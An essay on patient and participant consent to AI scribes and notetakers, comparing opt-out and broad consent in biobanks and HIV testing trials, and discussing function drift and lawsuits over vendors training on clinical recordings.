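Health care providers that use AI scribes face similar claims. A California suit accuses Sutter Health and Memorial Healthcare Services of sending recordings of medical visits to outside servers in violation of state and federal law, according to Feldesman's *Health Care Providers Face Lawsuit Over Use of AI Note-Taking Platform* (2026). If California's all-party rule applies to scribes, a doctor there would presumably need the daughter's consent as well as the patient's.

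### AI in encrypted group chats

Group chats raise the same problem in writing. Apps such as Signal and WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the sender and recipients can read them. If one member asks an AI assistant that runs on a company's servers to summarise the chat, that company may receive messages that the other members believed nobody outside the group could read.

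Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025), in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, recommend that AI assistants in encrypted apps be off by default, so that only people who opt in have them. They say group consent needs careful thought, but they don't specify in their recommendation whose agreement a group needs. They also say apps should make clear how protection differs between individual and group settings. Apple first released its Apple Intelligence features switched off, then turned them on by default, which Knodel and colleagues consider a breach of the recommendation.

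Opting in works well for individuals because someone who does nothing keeps full encryption. But in a group of six, one member who opts in can remove that protection for the other five. If that member's own phone produces the summary and sends nothing out, the others lose little, since the member could already read every message. Knodel and colleagues want apps to process messages on the device where possible. If the text leaves the phone in readable form, the whole group should have to agree.

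One member's consent does even less to justify training an AI on the messages. Knodel and colleagues consider training shared models on encrypted messages incompatible with the encryption, because a model's answers could leak what people wrote. They also point out that opting out later does not remove what a model has already learned, so a member who objects after training would be too late to withdraw their messages.

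### Recorded therapy sessions

Therapy usually involves only two people in the room, but both may have doubts about an AI tool recording them. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) describes how Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, uses Abridge, an AI scribe that records whole sessions, including mental health sessions. Therapists must get the patient's consent, but several told the reporter, Roxsy Lin, that the consent process doesn't cover where the recordings are stored, for how long, or who can access them. They said this is partly because Kaiser hasn't told them, even when they asked.

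Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a clinical social worker in Oakland, chose not to use the tool. She said managers often recommend it to colleagues under investigation for late paperwork, which she considers coercive because they feel they must use it or risk their jobs. As a union steward and bargaining committee member, she is a party to a dispute with Kaiser. A Permanente executive says the organisation adopted the tool after careful review and that patients and doctors received it well. If her account is accurate, some therapists who feel unable to refuse the tool are asking patients to consent to it, and those patients may also feel unable to refuse.

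Therapy patients also talk about people who aren't there. A man might describe a friend's drinking, or an affair that the friend has told nobody else about. He is entitled to discuss his own life with a therapist, including the friend's part in it, so this does the friend no obvious wrong. But a recording creates a copy that other people may be able to open, and even Illinois's therapy law gives the friend no say in whether the session is recorded.

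Asking the friend for consent would reveal that the man is in therapy and what he has been discussing. A clinic can protect the friend only by limiting what it records, deleting the audio quickly and restricting who can hear it. The therapist could pause the scribe when the conversation turns to someone else's secrets, though in therapy that might happen several times an hour.

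## When silence is taken as agreement

A clinic treats silence as agreement when it puts up a notice about its AI scribes and then records everyone who doesn't object. A meeting host does the same by announcing that anyone who stays on the call accepts the notetaker. Both are using an opt-out, in which recording goes ahead unless someone says no.

Silence can be genuine consent. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the philosopher A. John Simmons imagines a chairman who tells his board that the next meeting will be on Tuesday at 8:00 instead of the usual Thursday, and that everyone must attend. He asks for objections and nobody speaks. Simmons thinks every member has consented to the change as fully as if they had shouted "aye". He calls this tacit consent, where "tacit" describes only how the consent was given.

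Simmons sets five conditions for silence to count as consent. The members must know that the chairman is asking for their consent. They must know how to object, have a reasonable time to do so, and know when that time ends. Objecting must be reasonably easy and must not have extremely bad consequences for the objector. If the members could object only by turning a perfect back handspring, or if the chairman had every objector dismissed and jailed, their silence would not be consent.

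The consequences of objecting must be very bad to stop silence from counting as consent. Simmons says a member who keeps quiet because he is nervous of the chairman, or afraid of losing a lift to the station, has still consented. He would probably say the same of a patient who hears "any objections to the AI?" and is too shy to speak. The clinic may still be at fault for how it asked, as with a reluctant yes.

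Simmons is stricter about awareness. He rejects the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke's view that people consent to a government merely by travelling on its roads, calling it absurd that anyone could give binding consent without meaning to. He also denies that someone has consented just because they would have said yes if asked, since that only shows their attitude and consent is something a person does.

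Joseph Raz, another philosopher, makes a similar point using the example of a park, according to *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*. Visitors may have had notice that everyone who enters must follow certain rules, but they usually go in to enjoy themselves, without thinking about taking on obligations. For Raz, doing nothing is consent only if the person believes that it will change what someone else is allowed to do. A patient who sits down under a notice about AI scribes usually doesn't believe this, because she is just waiting for her appointment.

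### Opt-out for leftover tissue

Hospitals have long relied on silence when they keep tissue left over from operations and biopsies. Researchers use it later, usually under a code that links it to the patient's records. *Inclusion of Residual Tissue in Biobanks* (Giesbertz, Bredenoord and van Delden, 2012) reviews the arguments for and against this practice and concludes that opt-out is acceptable only under certain conditions. The hospital must make people aware that it will keep their tissue unless they object, give them adequate information and a genuine chance to object, and register objections properly. A committee should also check what researchers do with the samples.

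Giesbertz and colleagues call an opt-out that meets these conditions "thick" and one that doesn't "thin". They think a hospital should inform patients actively and preferably in person. Posters or leaflets in a waiting room are not enough, because most people reasonably assume the hospital throws leftover tissue away.

These conditions overlap with Simmons's, but they mostly concern what the hospital does, whereas Simmons also asks what each person knows. If a hospital explained everything carefully and some patients still did not take it in, it might have run a thick opt-out, but on Simmons's account those patients would not have consented. Giesbertz and colleagues also ask for safeguards that Simmons has no reason to mention, such as the committee, which protects people whether or not they were paying attention.

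### The Dutch tissue trial

*A randomised controlled trial of consent procedures* (Rebers, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2016) tested how much patients know when a hospital takes their silence as agreement. The trial randomly assigned 1,319 patients in six Dutch hospitals to one of three consent procedures, without telling them about the trial at that stage.

- **Plain opt-out** was the hospitals' normal practice. Staff said nothing to patients about research on leftover tissue, though some hospitals mentioned it in a general leaflet.
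- **Opt-out with active information** began with a short spoken explanation, which the researchers expected to take about a minute. Patients also received a leaflet with a form to send back only if they objected.
- **Written opt-in** used a similar explanation and a five-page leaflet, but the hospital could use the tissue only if the patient sent back a signed form. A stamped envelope came with it.

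| | Plain opt-out | Opt-out with active information | Written opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 445 | 434 | 440 |
| Patients who said no | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patients who never returned the consent form | – | – | 172 |
| Tissue available for research | 100% | 99.8% | 60.7% |
| Questionnaire respondents who knew the hospital might store tissue | 30% | 71% | 71% |

The paper's abstract gives the two opt-out availability figures the wrong way round; the ones here come from its main text.

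The last row comes from a questionnaire that the researchers sent six weeks later, which only 51% of the patients completed. Respondents were probably more attentive than the rest. In the opt-in group, 73% of respondents had returned the consent form, compared with 61% of the whole group. Awareness among all the patients was therefore probably lower than the last row suggests, although some may have known at the time and forgotten.

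Nobody objected under plain opt-out, but seven in ten respondents had no reason to object because they did not know that the hospital might keep their tissue. On Simmons's account, at most about three in ten could have consented by staying silent. The real share was probably smaller, since patients can know that a hospital stores tissue without knowing that researchers may use it or that they can refuse.

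Active information more than doubled awareness, yet only one patient in 434 objected, which is the trial's best evidence that most Dutch patients don't mind the storage. The trial also shows the limits of a thick opt-out, because 29% of the respondents who had received a personal explanation and a leaflet were unaware of the storage six weeks later.

The 172 unreturned forms are just as hard to interpret. Only one person in the opt-in group refused. Across the whole trial, 95% of respondents said that researchers could use their tissue, so at least a third of the opt-in respondents who had not returned the form, and probably most of them, were willing. The hospitals lost tissue from willing people who never got round to posting the form.

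Rebers and colleagues recommend opt-out with active information, which the participating doctors and nurses also preferred. Patients' preferences are less clear. In the questionnaire, 53% preferred written opt-in and 31% opt-out with information. When the researchers interviewed 146 of the respondents by telephone, 37% preferred opt-out with information, 17% written opt-in and 12% plain opt-out, while the rest had no clear preference. The results may differ because the interviewers explained the options better, but people who already favoured opt-out with information were also more likely to be interviewed.

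Patients also tended to favour the consent procedure they had just experienced. In the questionnaire, 64% of the opt-in group preferred opt-in, compared with 43% of the group that had been through opt-out with information. Patients' approval of their hospital's consent procedure is therefore weak evidence in its favour.

### What silent patients turn out to think

*A trial of consent procedures for future research* (Vermeulen, Schmidt and colleagues, 2009), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, followed up patients who had said nothing. It involved 264 cancer patients at one Dutch hospital. Of the 73 who received opt-out with active information, two sent back the objection form, but interviews showed that both had misunderstood the instructions and had no objection. Two other patients wrote in the questionnaire that they had wanted to refuse, but the hospital's forms had not recorded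 their objections. One was in the opt-in group and the other in the comparison group, which had received only the hospital's general leaflet.

The general leaflet included a 170-word passage on tissue research. Of the respondents who had received only this leaflet, 73% had not seen the passage or did not remember it, though a hospital could truthfully say it had informed them all.

Nearly all the patients in this trial accepted research on their tissue, but 49% of respondents opposed its use in commercial research. Patients could not express that objection by staying silent or by signing a general form. In the NYU survey, many patients who agreed to an AI scribe likewise did not want its vendor to have their data.

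Radboud University Medical Center, in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, went further and switched from opt-out to opt-in consent. Lutomski and Manders report in *From opt-out to opt-in consent for secondary use of medical data* (2024) that an internal check had found that about nine in ten patients did not know researchers could use their records and leftover samples. From January 2020, the hospital asked every eligible new patient for permission, through its online portal or at the reception desk. Of the 101,437 patients it had approached by June 2023, 65.3% agreed, 7.9% refused and 26.8% gave no answer.

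The 7.9% who refused are 8,059 people. Under the old system, most of them would presumably have stayed silent because they didn't know there was anything to refuse, and the hospital would have counted them as agreeing. The refusal rate was far higher than in the trial by Rebers and colleagues, perhaps because the hospital asked about medical records as well as tissue, and perhaps because saying no at a desk is easier than posting a form.

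Early in the project, staff followed up 700 patients who had not answered. They got a decision about research from 363, of whom 316 (87%) agreed and 47 refused. Most had stayed silent because they missed the question or thought they had already said yes.

### Three ways to offer an HIV test

People are often unaware of what a hospital does with their tissue, but a trial at San Francisco General Hospital showed that defaults also affect people who have just heard an offer in person. Between 2011 and 2013, researchers led by Juan Carlos Montoy had staff there offer HIV tests to emergency department patients. According to aidsmap's *Opt-out approach can boost HIV testing rates*, staff told each patient that the department routinely offered the test to everyone and that results took one to two hours, then ended with one of three sentences that a computer chose at random.

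In the opt-in group, staff told patients they could "let me, your nurse, or your doctor know" if they wanted a test, and 38.0% took one. In the active-choice group, staff asked "Would you like a test today?" and 51.3% accepted. In the opt-out group, staff said "You will be tested unless you decline" and 65.9% had the test.

These figures cover 4,800 patients, each of whom heard a randomly chosen wording, so the groups should have wanted the test about equally. For about 28 patients in every 100, then, the result depended on the wording. The opt-out wording added 14.6 percentage points compared with the direct question, so more than a fifth of the people it counted as accepting would not have said yes if staff had asked them. The opt-in wording missed about 13 in 100 patients who would have said yes to a question but didn't speak up on their own.

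The wording also had more effect than money. *Cash incentives versus defaults for HIV testing* (Montoy, Dow and Kaplan, 2018) reports the full trial of 8,715 patients, in which staff offered some of them $1, $5 or $10 to take the test. Switching from opt-in to opt-out wording raised acceptance by 23.9 percentage points, while offering $10 raised it by 15 points and offering $1 made no clear difference.

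The trial has some weaknesses. Staff knew which sentence they were using, and acceptance varied a good deal between staff members, even though they followed a script. I.M. Matters' *Patients more likely to accept ‘opt-out’ HIV screening in ED* (2016) reports that an editorial published with the study called the opt-in sentence "unrealistic", because a clinician would be unlikely to mention the test without asking whether the patient wanted it. This criticism doesn't apply to the comparison between the direct question and the opt-out. The opt-out wording also had less effect on patients at high risk of HIV, perhaps because they had already thought about testing and were surer of what they wanted.

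People don't always accept a default. When a Singapore hospital began testing inpatients for HIV unless they declined, 32,675 of 41,543 eligible patients (79%) opted out (Chua, Leo and colleagues, 2012, *Opt-out of Voluntary HIV Testing*). *HIV Testing Uptake According to Opt-In, Opt-Out or Risk-Based Testing Approaches*, a review of 150 studies, found average uptake of 64.3% with opt-out and 59.8% with opt-in, a much smaller gap than in San Francisco. But the settings in those studies varied widely, so the randomised trial is a better guide to the effect of the wording itself.

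A patient satisfaction survey would not have settled which wording was best. In *A Comparison of Patient Satisfaction*, White, Scribner and colleagues (2012) surveyed people who had completed HIV screening in an emergency department in Oakland, California, and found that 95% were satisfied under opt-in and 94% under opt-out.

### Why defaults move people

The economists Goldin and Reck note that many models could explain why people stick with defaults, including limited attention and status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. Effort also matters, because accepting the default takes none. A default can also work as a recommendation. Giesbertz and colleagues think that an opt-out system for tissue research implies that giving tissue is the right thing to do, while an opt-in system makes giving it look exceptional.

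Whether silence counts as consent depends on why people stay silent. On Simmons's account, people who never noticed the choice haven't consented. If they noticed but found objecting too much trouble, it depends on how much trouble it was. Posting a form in a stamped envelope is easy by normal standards, but 172 patients in the Dutch trial didn't do it. A patient who goes along because she takes the default as advice and trusts the hospital may well have consented, as she would have by following her doctor's recommendation.

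Inattention and effort can't explain much of the San Francisco result, because staff spoke to every patient directly and declining took no more effort than accepting. Many patients probably heard "You will be tested unless you decline" as a sign that testing was normal and sensible. Others may have felt awkward about refusing, like the people who handed over their phones.

Following such a recommendation is reasonable when the test is mainly for the patient's good. It is less clear that patients should treat an AI scribe's default as a recommendation. The clinic wants the scribe partly to save its doctors' time, and the vendor may want the data, so having the scribe on by default is weaker evidence of what is good for the patient.

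### The case for opt-out

The simplest argument for opt-out is that some default is unavoidable. The Dutch hospitals had to do something with the tissue of the 172 patients who never answered, and either using it or leaving it out would have gone against the wishes of some of them. This is a good argument when a hospital has tried and failed to get an answer, but it doesn't justify ceasing to ask or favor either default.

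Supporters of opt-out also argue that treating silence as a yes makes fewer mistakes than treating it as a no, because most people agree. For leftover tissue they are probably right. Of the silent Radboud patients who gave a decision when staff followed up, 87% said yes. But Giesbertz and colleagues reply that majority approval is a democratic principle and shouldn't deprive anyone of the right to decide for themselves. The mistakes also affect some groups more than others. At Radboud, 8% of patients born in the Netherlands refused, compared with 20% of those born in Turkey and 25% of those born in Morocco. In the fertility department, 17% refused. Immigrants may also be less likely to notice a leaflet in Dutch, so an opt-out could easily include many of the people who most want to refuse.

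The majority in favor of AI scribes is smaller, at least once people know the details. In the NYU survey, 46 of 103 patients refused the scribe after the fuller explanation. If all 103 had kept quiet and their clinic had taken silence as agreement, it would have recorded those 46 too.

The strongest practical argument for opt-out is that consent forms exclude busy and disadvantaged people. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies of permission to reuse health records. Only one randomly assigned people to opt-in or opt-out. In that study, researchers wrote to Australian mothers about linking their children's vaccination and hospital records. When the letter asked for permission, 21% of the mothers gave it. When it asked them to reply only if they objected, 95.6% let the link go ahead. So for about three-quarters of these mothers,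 the outcome depended on how the researchers treated an unanswered letter.

People who agree under opt-in tend to have more education, higher incomes and better health. In a New Zealand breast cancer registry, 13% of patients without recorded consent had cancer that had spread, compared with 3% of those who consented. Staff may never have asked some of the patients without recorded consent. A registry that leaves out the sickest patients will make survival look better than it is.

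Researchers can recover much of this loss by changing how they ask. When de Man and colleagues pooled the opt-in studies by method, 56.5% of people agreed when asked by post, 85.5% when asked aloud, and 90.3% when the question was part of registration or intake. The two opt-out studies reached 95.6% and 96.8%. These studies covered different people and purposes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that asking by post lowers agreement more than requiring an explicit yes does.

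A scribe doesn't face this problem, since a doctor doesn't need a representative sample of visits to write one patient's note. Giesbertz and colleagues also discuss the claim that patients have a moral duty to support research because everyone benefits from it. Critics answer that people already contribute through taxes, and that the same argument could apply to many other good causes. Even if patients do have this duty, it would be odd to extend it to letting their doctor save time on typing.

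Opt-out also takes less staff time, though the saving is smaller when patients are properly informed. In the trial by Rebers and colleagues, staff said they spent an average of 3.0 minutes per patient informing people and answering questions under opt-in, and 1.7 minutes under opt-out with active information. Plain opt-out takes almost no time because nobody tells the patients anything. Most of the work in a good opt-out is explaining, and a clinic that has already explained needs only a few more seconds to ask for a yes, if the patient is present.

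### A stored sample and a live conversation

A tissue donor has usually gone home by the time a researcher wants the sample, so the hospital has to rely on post, email or a form. A patient at an appointment is sitting opposite the doctor and will answer if the doctor asks about the AI scribe and waits, so there is no equivalent of the 172 unreturned forms. The best reason for counting silence as agreement, that people can't or don't reply, therefore mostly doesn't apply.

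Silence is easier to justify as a form of consent in a large meeting, where asking forty people one by one about a notetaker would be tedious, but the host has to take care. Tom, the host of the imagined project meeting, could say aloud that he would like to use the notetaker and who will keep the recording, ask for objections, invite people to message him privately, and wait a minute before starting. This would meet Simmons's conditions for most people on the call, and it is probably enough for a routine planning meeting. With six people, though, asking each one would take no longer than this.

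A banner that appears on the screen as people join is much weaker. Some participants will be reading something else, and others will have dialled in by phone. Nobody has told them that silence counts as a yes or how long they have to object. Someone who joins late may not see any announcement.

Silence is even weaker evidence of agreement if the only way to object is to leave. Simmons quotes the philosopher David Hume, who scoffed at the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. Hume compared it to claiming that a man aboard a ship accepts the captain's authority, although others carried him on while he slept and he would drown if he left. Leaving a video call rarely has such severe consequences, but they can still be serious enough to keep people from objecting, as when an employee would have to walk out of her own performance review or a feverish patient would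 have to go home without seeing a doctor.

Recording also affects a conversation, because what people say depends on who they think is listening. Many of the NYU patients expected to censor themselves in front of a scribe for this reason. Keeping a biopsy doesn't change the tissue, which already exists when the hospital decides to store it. A donor who misses the leaflet loses control over tissue she had already given up, whereas a patient who misses the notice about the scribe may say things she would otherwise have kept to herself.

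People also have less time to object to AI in a live conversation. If a patient reads the hospital's leaflet a month after her operation, staff can often still remove her sample before anyone uses it. But conversation software captures each sentence as the person speaks, so switching it off protects only what they say next.

A clinic also cannot easily tell in advance which conversations are too sensitive for an opt-out. Giesbertz and colleagues would require explicit consent for tissue research that carries higher risks or uses controversial techniques, for sensitive material such as eggs and sperm, and for vulnerable patients such as those in psychiatric care. A hospital can usually identify these cases beforehand because it knows what tissue it has stored and what the researchers plan to do. Some conversations, such as therapy sessions and sexual health appointments, are just as predictable.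 But a patient who came in about a sore knee may suddenly mention an abusive partner, and an AI scribe that was on by default will already have recorded it.

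## Agreeing once to uses that are not yet known

A patient who gives spoken consent to an AI scribe after a fair explanation agrees to the product as it is that day. Suppose she agrees in January to software that writes notes. In June the vendor adds a feature that suggests diagnoses, and in September it starts training its next model on stored recordings. The clinic still has her January consent on file and must decide whether it covers either new use.

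Biobanks have faced this problem for decades, because they collect samples long before anyone knows which studies will use them. *To donate or not to donate?*, a survey of medical, nursing and pharmacy students, distinguishes specific, tiered, broad and blanket consent, which differ in how much a single agreement allows. Some biobanks are also developing dynamic consent, which lets people manage their choices over time, usually online. A clinic could ask patients for any of these kinds of consent to its use of AI.

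| Type of consent | What the person permits | How a clinic might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | One stated use | "May I use an AI scribe to write the note of today's visit?" |
| Tiered | The categories of use she picks | "Which of these do you accept: writing your notes, suggesting diagnoses, improving the company's software?" |
| Broad | A range of future uses, under stated limits and oversight | "May we use AI for your paperwork, now and in future? It will not advise on your treatment, a committee will approve each new tool, and you can withdraw at any time." |
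| Blanket | Any future use | "May we use AI in your care?" |
| Dynamic | Whatever she has currently switched on | "We will message you before we use AI in a new way, and you can change your earlier answers on the portal." |

A patient may say yes to a request for either broad or blanket consent. Her consent is broad only if the clinic has promised her some limits on future uses and someone makes the clinic keep to them.

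### Permitting a kind of use

Researchers used to store and study leftover biological samples without asking anyone. Once most of them accepted that they needed permission, they disagreed about how often to ask. In *One-time general consent for research on biological samples*, Wendler (2006) argued that asking once for general permission was the best approach, based on 30 studies of what people wanted, with more than 33,000 participants. He also warned that ethics boards were recommending so many forms of consent that the confusion could make the samples less useful and the research more expensive.

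Christine Grady and her colleagues defended broad consent in 2015. They defined it as a donor's permission for an unspecified range of future research, subject to a few restrictions. *A Preliminary Study to Explore the Informed Consent Approach* (Azahar, Mohd Yusof and Azhar, 2022) adopts this definition. Other defenders add that a governing body must oversee the research.

Broad consent rests on the idea that people can sensibly permit a kind of thing without knowing each instance. A woman who leaves her house keys with a neighbour for a month knows that he is there to water the plants and deal with leaks, that her sister will look in, and that she can ask for the keys back, even though she doesn't know which days he will come in or what he will have to fix. Broad consent also fits Millum and Bromwich's view that disclosure protects people from having facts withheld, because a researcher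 who admits that nobody yet knows what the future studies will be is withholding nothing.

*Linking pre-existing biorepositories for medical research* (Lieb, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) describes how one-time consent to future uses works in a network of biobanks in northern Germany. Researchers apply to a central office for samples. The biobank that holds the samples and the local ethics committee each check whether the project fits what the donors agreed to, and no project goes ahead without the ethics committee's approval. A steering committee, which includes a patient organisation, can overturn the decision. The office handles more than 100 requests a year, over 95% of them straightforward. Donors can withdraw, but they also accept unlimited storage and the possible transfer of their samples to third parties, so their protection comes mostly from the people who check each project.

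### When broad consent feels like blanket consent

Critics object that nobody can be informed about research that doesn't exist yet. Azahar and colleagues agree, and keep the term "informed consent" for biobanks only because it is in common use. The objection goes too far if it rules out every general permission, such as giving a neighbour your keys. But a description that excludes nothing tells the donor very little. As a rough test, she should be able to name something her consent does not cover.

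Some donors to a Norwegian biobank concluded that they couldn't consent once to uses of their blood that were not yet known. Between 1995 and 1997, the Nord-Trøndelag Health Survey (HUNT) recruited about 65,000 people and stored their blood. Researchers later wanted to use the blood for genetic studies, and people disagreed about whether the original consent allowed that. In 2002 HUNT wrote to the participants to explain the plan and remind them that they could withdraw. It took silence as consent, and 1,187 people (1.9%) withdrew.

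*«If you give them your little finger, they'll tear off your entire arm»* (Ursin, Ytterhus and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews from 2004 with some of the people who left. Their main worry was commercial use. They also felt that HUNT's description of future research was so general that they had in effect given blanket consent. One withdrew on realising that the researchers didn't know what they would use the samples for. Another, who would have trusted HUNT more if it had asked again periodically, said, "I haven't given them my blood, they've just got a licence."

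People who stayed in HUNT had much the same worries about companies and genetics as those who left but, unlike them, assumed that HUNT and its ethics committees would allow only cautious, uncontroversial research. Both groups had received the same information, so many of these limits were assumptions made by those who stayed. Their trust may have been well placed, but donors who rely on unstated limits can't easily complain when researchers cross them.

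The interviews are weak evidence of how common these views were. The researchers contacted 573 of those who had withdrawn, and only eight took part, probably people with unusually strong opinions. Most of those who had withdrawn later rejoined HUNT and gave new samples, and Ursin and colleagues think many had misunderstood the letter. The 1.9% therefore includes people who had no objection, and some of the other 98% probably never read the letter.

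Professionals can also confuse broad consent with blanket consent. Azahar and colleagues interviewed nine people in Malaysia who worked with biobanks or knew the field well, including two members of research ethics committees and three people with legal backgrounds. The interviewees described their country's system as broad consent, but several of their explanations were closer to blanket consent. One said the consent form gives donors no rights over their data. Most thought Malaysia had no specific guidelines for biobanks, although a national committee had published guidelines on research with human samples. Nine interviews can't show how Malaysian biobanks operate. Still, the limits in broad consent are unlikely to protect donors much if the people who apply them don't know what they are.

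### Whether people accept broad consent

Large surveys have found more support for broad consent than the HUNT interviews did. In the US, the eMERGE research network, which combines genetic data with medical records, surveyed 13,000 patients. *Studying the impact of translational genomic research* (Clayton, Smith and colleagues, 2023) reports that about two-thirds said they would take part regardless of the type of consent or how widely researchers shared the data. Black respondents were more reluctant, as were people with less education, lower incomes, less trust in researchers or more concern about privacy. A biobank that designs its consent form for the majority may therefore suit others badly.

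Nansumba, Flaviano and colleagues (2022) gave 500 outpatients in Uganda a short consent form for storing leftover samples, and 86.2% accepted (*Health care users' acceptance of broad consent for storage of biological materials*). Of those who found the form understandable, 92% accepted, compared with 76% of those who found it only partly understandable. Better information may therefore raise acceptance as well as lower it. But the question was hypothetical, since no samples were stored, and people who already liked the idea may have been more likely to say they understood the form.

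It is also unclear how well the Ugandan patients understood the details. Nansumba and colleagues write that 46.5% wrongly believed that only the national biorepository would use their samples, but their table seems to mean that 46.5% correctly rejected this and 36.8% believed it. If the table is read the other way, most respondents said both that they could withdraw and that they couldn't. On either reading, more than half were wrong or unsure about where their samples might go.

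People accept broad consent less often when the request is real than when it is hypothetical. In a German emergency department, 58.8% of 535 patients agreed to broad consent for research on their data and samples, according to *Broad consent in the emergency department*. Of the patients who rated the process, 95.1% said they had understood the content well. They probably overestimated their understanding, because Gesine Richter and her colleagues, in a study summarised by Lieb and colleagues, found that German donors had only a modest understanding of the broad consent they accepted.

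Acceptance also depends on the research. In *Japanese attitudes toward cell donation in human brain organoid research*, 15% of respondents were willing to donate under broad consent when told that scientists might use their cells to grow brain organoids, which are small clusters of brain-like tissue. 36% refused and 37% said it depended. Those who explained what it depended on most often wanted to know the nature and purpose of the research.

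People may also accept broad consent without preferring it. In *To donate or not to donate?*, about half of each group of students wanted specific consent, only about a tenth chose broad consent, and somewhat more chose blanket consent. Perhaps students who were happy to hand over the decision saw little need for restrictions.

Wendler's case relies on what people want, and the evidence on this is mixed. Many people will sign a general permission for ordinary medical research, even if they can't describe it accurately afterwards. They seem to do so because they trust the institution or the person asking. Bosisio, Barazzetti and colleagues (2020) studied recruitment at a hospital in Lausanne, Switzerland, in *Patients’ decision to contribute to a biobank*, and concluded that the relationship with the recruiter is important to patients' decisions. With AI, a patient may trust her doctor but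 know nothing about the company that supplies the software.

### A clause in the registration form

Some clinics may rely on a sentence in the registration form, such as "We may use artificial intelligence in your care." A patient who signs it has given blanket consent at best, because the sentence doesn't exclude any use, name anyone who will check new tools, or explain how to withdraw. It would cover an AI scribe, a chatbot that answers her messages and software that ranks patients for surgery. Wendler and Grady were defending permission for a recognisable kind of research, so their arguments don't support this sentence.

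A hospital may not need patients' permission to use software such as a sepsis alert. In that case, the sentence they sign is only a notice, and the hospital should not count their signatures as consent to an AI scribe.

Broad consent for AI would need to be developed further. A hospital might ask permission to use AI only for documentation, promise that no company will use the recordings for its own products, and let a committee that includes patients decide whether each new tool fits the permission given. A patient could then identify uses she had not agreed to.

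A clinic needs broad consent less than a biobank does, because it can ask returning patients about new uses in person. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at EPIC, a US privacy group unrelated to the records vendor Epic, wants clinics to ask for consent separately from other paperwork and more than once. "Once every 10 years is not enough," she says in EPIC's *Does AI belong in the exam room?* (2026).

CTRC's *Ambient Listening AI Scribe Consent Guide* (2026) tells clinicians to get consent at every telehealth visit in California. It also advises them to stop recording at once if a patient withdraws consent, and suggests writing "AI scribe explained; patient verbally consented/declined" in the medical record. This note shows whether the patient agreed, but not what she agreed to. If the clinic also kept a dated copy of the explanation its staff were using, it could check whether that explanation covered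 a feature added later.

### Function drift

Function drift is the gradual spread of a tool beyond the use people agreed to. It can happen without anyone intending to mislead, because software companies regularly update their products and a clinic may receive a new feature without buying anything.

An AI scribe that already has the transcript can start suggesting diagnoses or prescriptions without any new equipment. The patient sees the same phone on the desk, but the software now influences her treatment. Far fewer of the NYU patients were comfortable with that than with note-taking. In Sisson's *Does AI belong in the exam room?*, a San Diego Union-Tribune story, Geoghegan describes the move from transcription to decision-making as the bigger issue.

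, a San Diego Union-Tribune story, Geoghegan describes the move from transcription to decision-making as the bigger issue.

A company that receives recordings to write notes can also use them to build products. The doctor and patient may never notice, since nothing changes in the consulting room. Shannon Hartsfield, a lawyer quoted in CCSB's *Wade’s Health Law Highlights for August 26, 2025* (2025), says that vendors may not use protected health information for their own purposes. But HIPAA, the US health privacy law, doesn't restrict information once the details that identify the patient are properly removed. A vendor may therefore be able to lawfully train AI on de-identified transcripts, even if the patient would have objected.

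Patients should be asked again when a change falls outside the description they heard, or when many of those who agreed would probably have refused had they known about it. If the vendor improves its speech recognition, no new request is needed because the patient is still getting what she agreed to. Adding diagnostic suggestions requires one if the doctor asked only about notes. Using patients' data to train the vendor's models meets both conditions, given how many of the NYU patients objected to the vendor having their data. A change of vendor is less clear, but if the new company accepts the same limits, telling patients before their next visit is probably enough.

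The clinic has to ask before the change, because some uses are hard to reverse. HUNT could promise to destroy the blood of anyone who withdrew, but a company can't easily remove one patient's words from a model it has already trained.

For recordings already in storage, the clinic is in much the same position as a biobank, because the patient has gone home. It could write to her and wait for her consent, or have each project reviewed, as the German biobanks do. Deleting the audio as soon as the doctor signs the note would be simpler and would leave much less that needs her consent.

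### The suit against Dayton Children's Hospital

WHIO's *Dayton Children’s Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026) reports on a lawsuit against the Ohio hospital, filed in federal court as a class action, that alleges both missing consent and drift. According to the complaint, nobody told a family that the Abridge scribe was "listening, capturing, and preserving every word spoken in the room".

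Van Alstin (2026), in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, reports that the parent who brought the case has two children who received care at the hospital, including mental health care. The suit alleges that recordings went to Abridge's servers, that the company used them to improve its products, and that the hospital sometimes did not mention the AI training when it asked parents for consent. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations, and no court has yet decided whether they are true.

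If nobody told the parent about the scribe, she did not consent to any use of it. If staff did mention it, the scope of her consent depends on what they described. Dayton Children's announced Abridge as a way to turn medical conversations into structured documentation and reduce paperwork. A parent who agreed to have her conversation recorded on that basis could reasonably say that she had not agreed to its use in product development. The hospital says it uses HIPAA-compliant technology, which could be true even if Abridge trained on the conversations, provided it had de-identified them first.

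Parents consent for their children, who eventually become entitled to decide for themselves. When young participants in eMERGE turned 18, researchers had to ask them for their own consent before continuing, and sometimes couldn't find them. A hospital that keeps a recording of an eight-year-old's therapy session could ask the patient for consent ten years later, but this would achieve little if a company had already trained a model on the session.

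Other patients have sued over similar tools. Sisson reports a suit accusing Sharp HealthCare in San Diego of recording visits without written consent. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor’s office* (O’Brien, 2026) describes another under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law.

### The Washington ruling on access to recordings

A patient who agrees to an AI scribe may not be able to get the recording it makes. An AI scribe recorded Gail Renee Raphael's telehealth visit with her primary care doctor in March 2026, and she later sought the audio, according to Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?*. In August a judge in Clark County, Washington, ruled against her in *Raphael v. Mantei*, treating the audio as administrative, like handwritten notes. The AMA had filed a brief supporting the winning side. Other courts don't have to follow the decision.

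The ruling is about access, but it depends on what the recording is for. Comparing the audio to a doctor's handwritten notes makes sense if the scribe uses it to draft the record and then deletes it. The comparison is much weaker if a vendor keeps the audio to develop software, because handwritten notes aren't used that way. A clinic that refuses a patient her recording because its purpose is administrative should therefore find it hard to justify letting the vendor use the same audio more widely.

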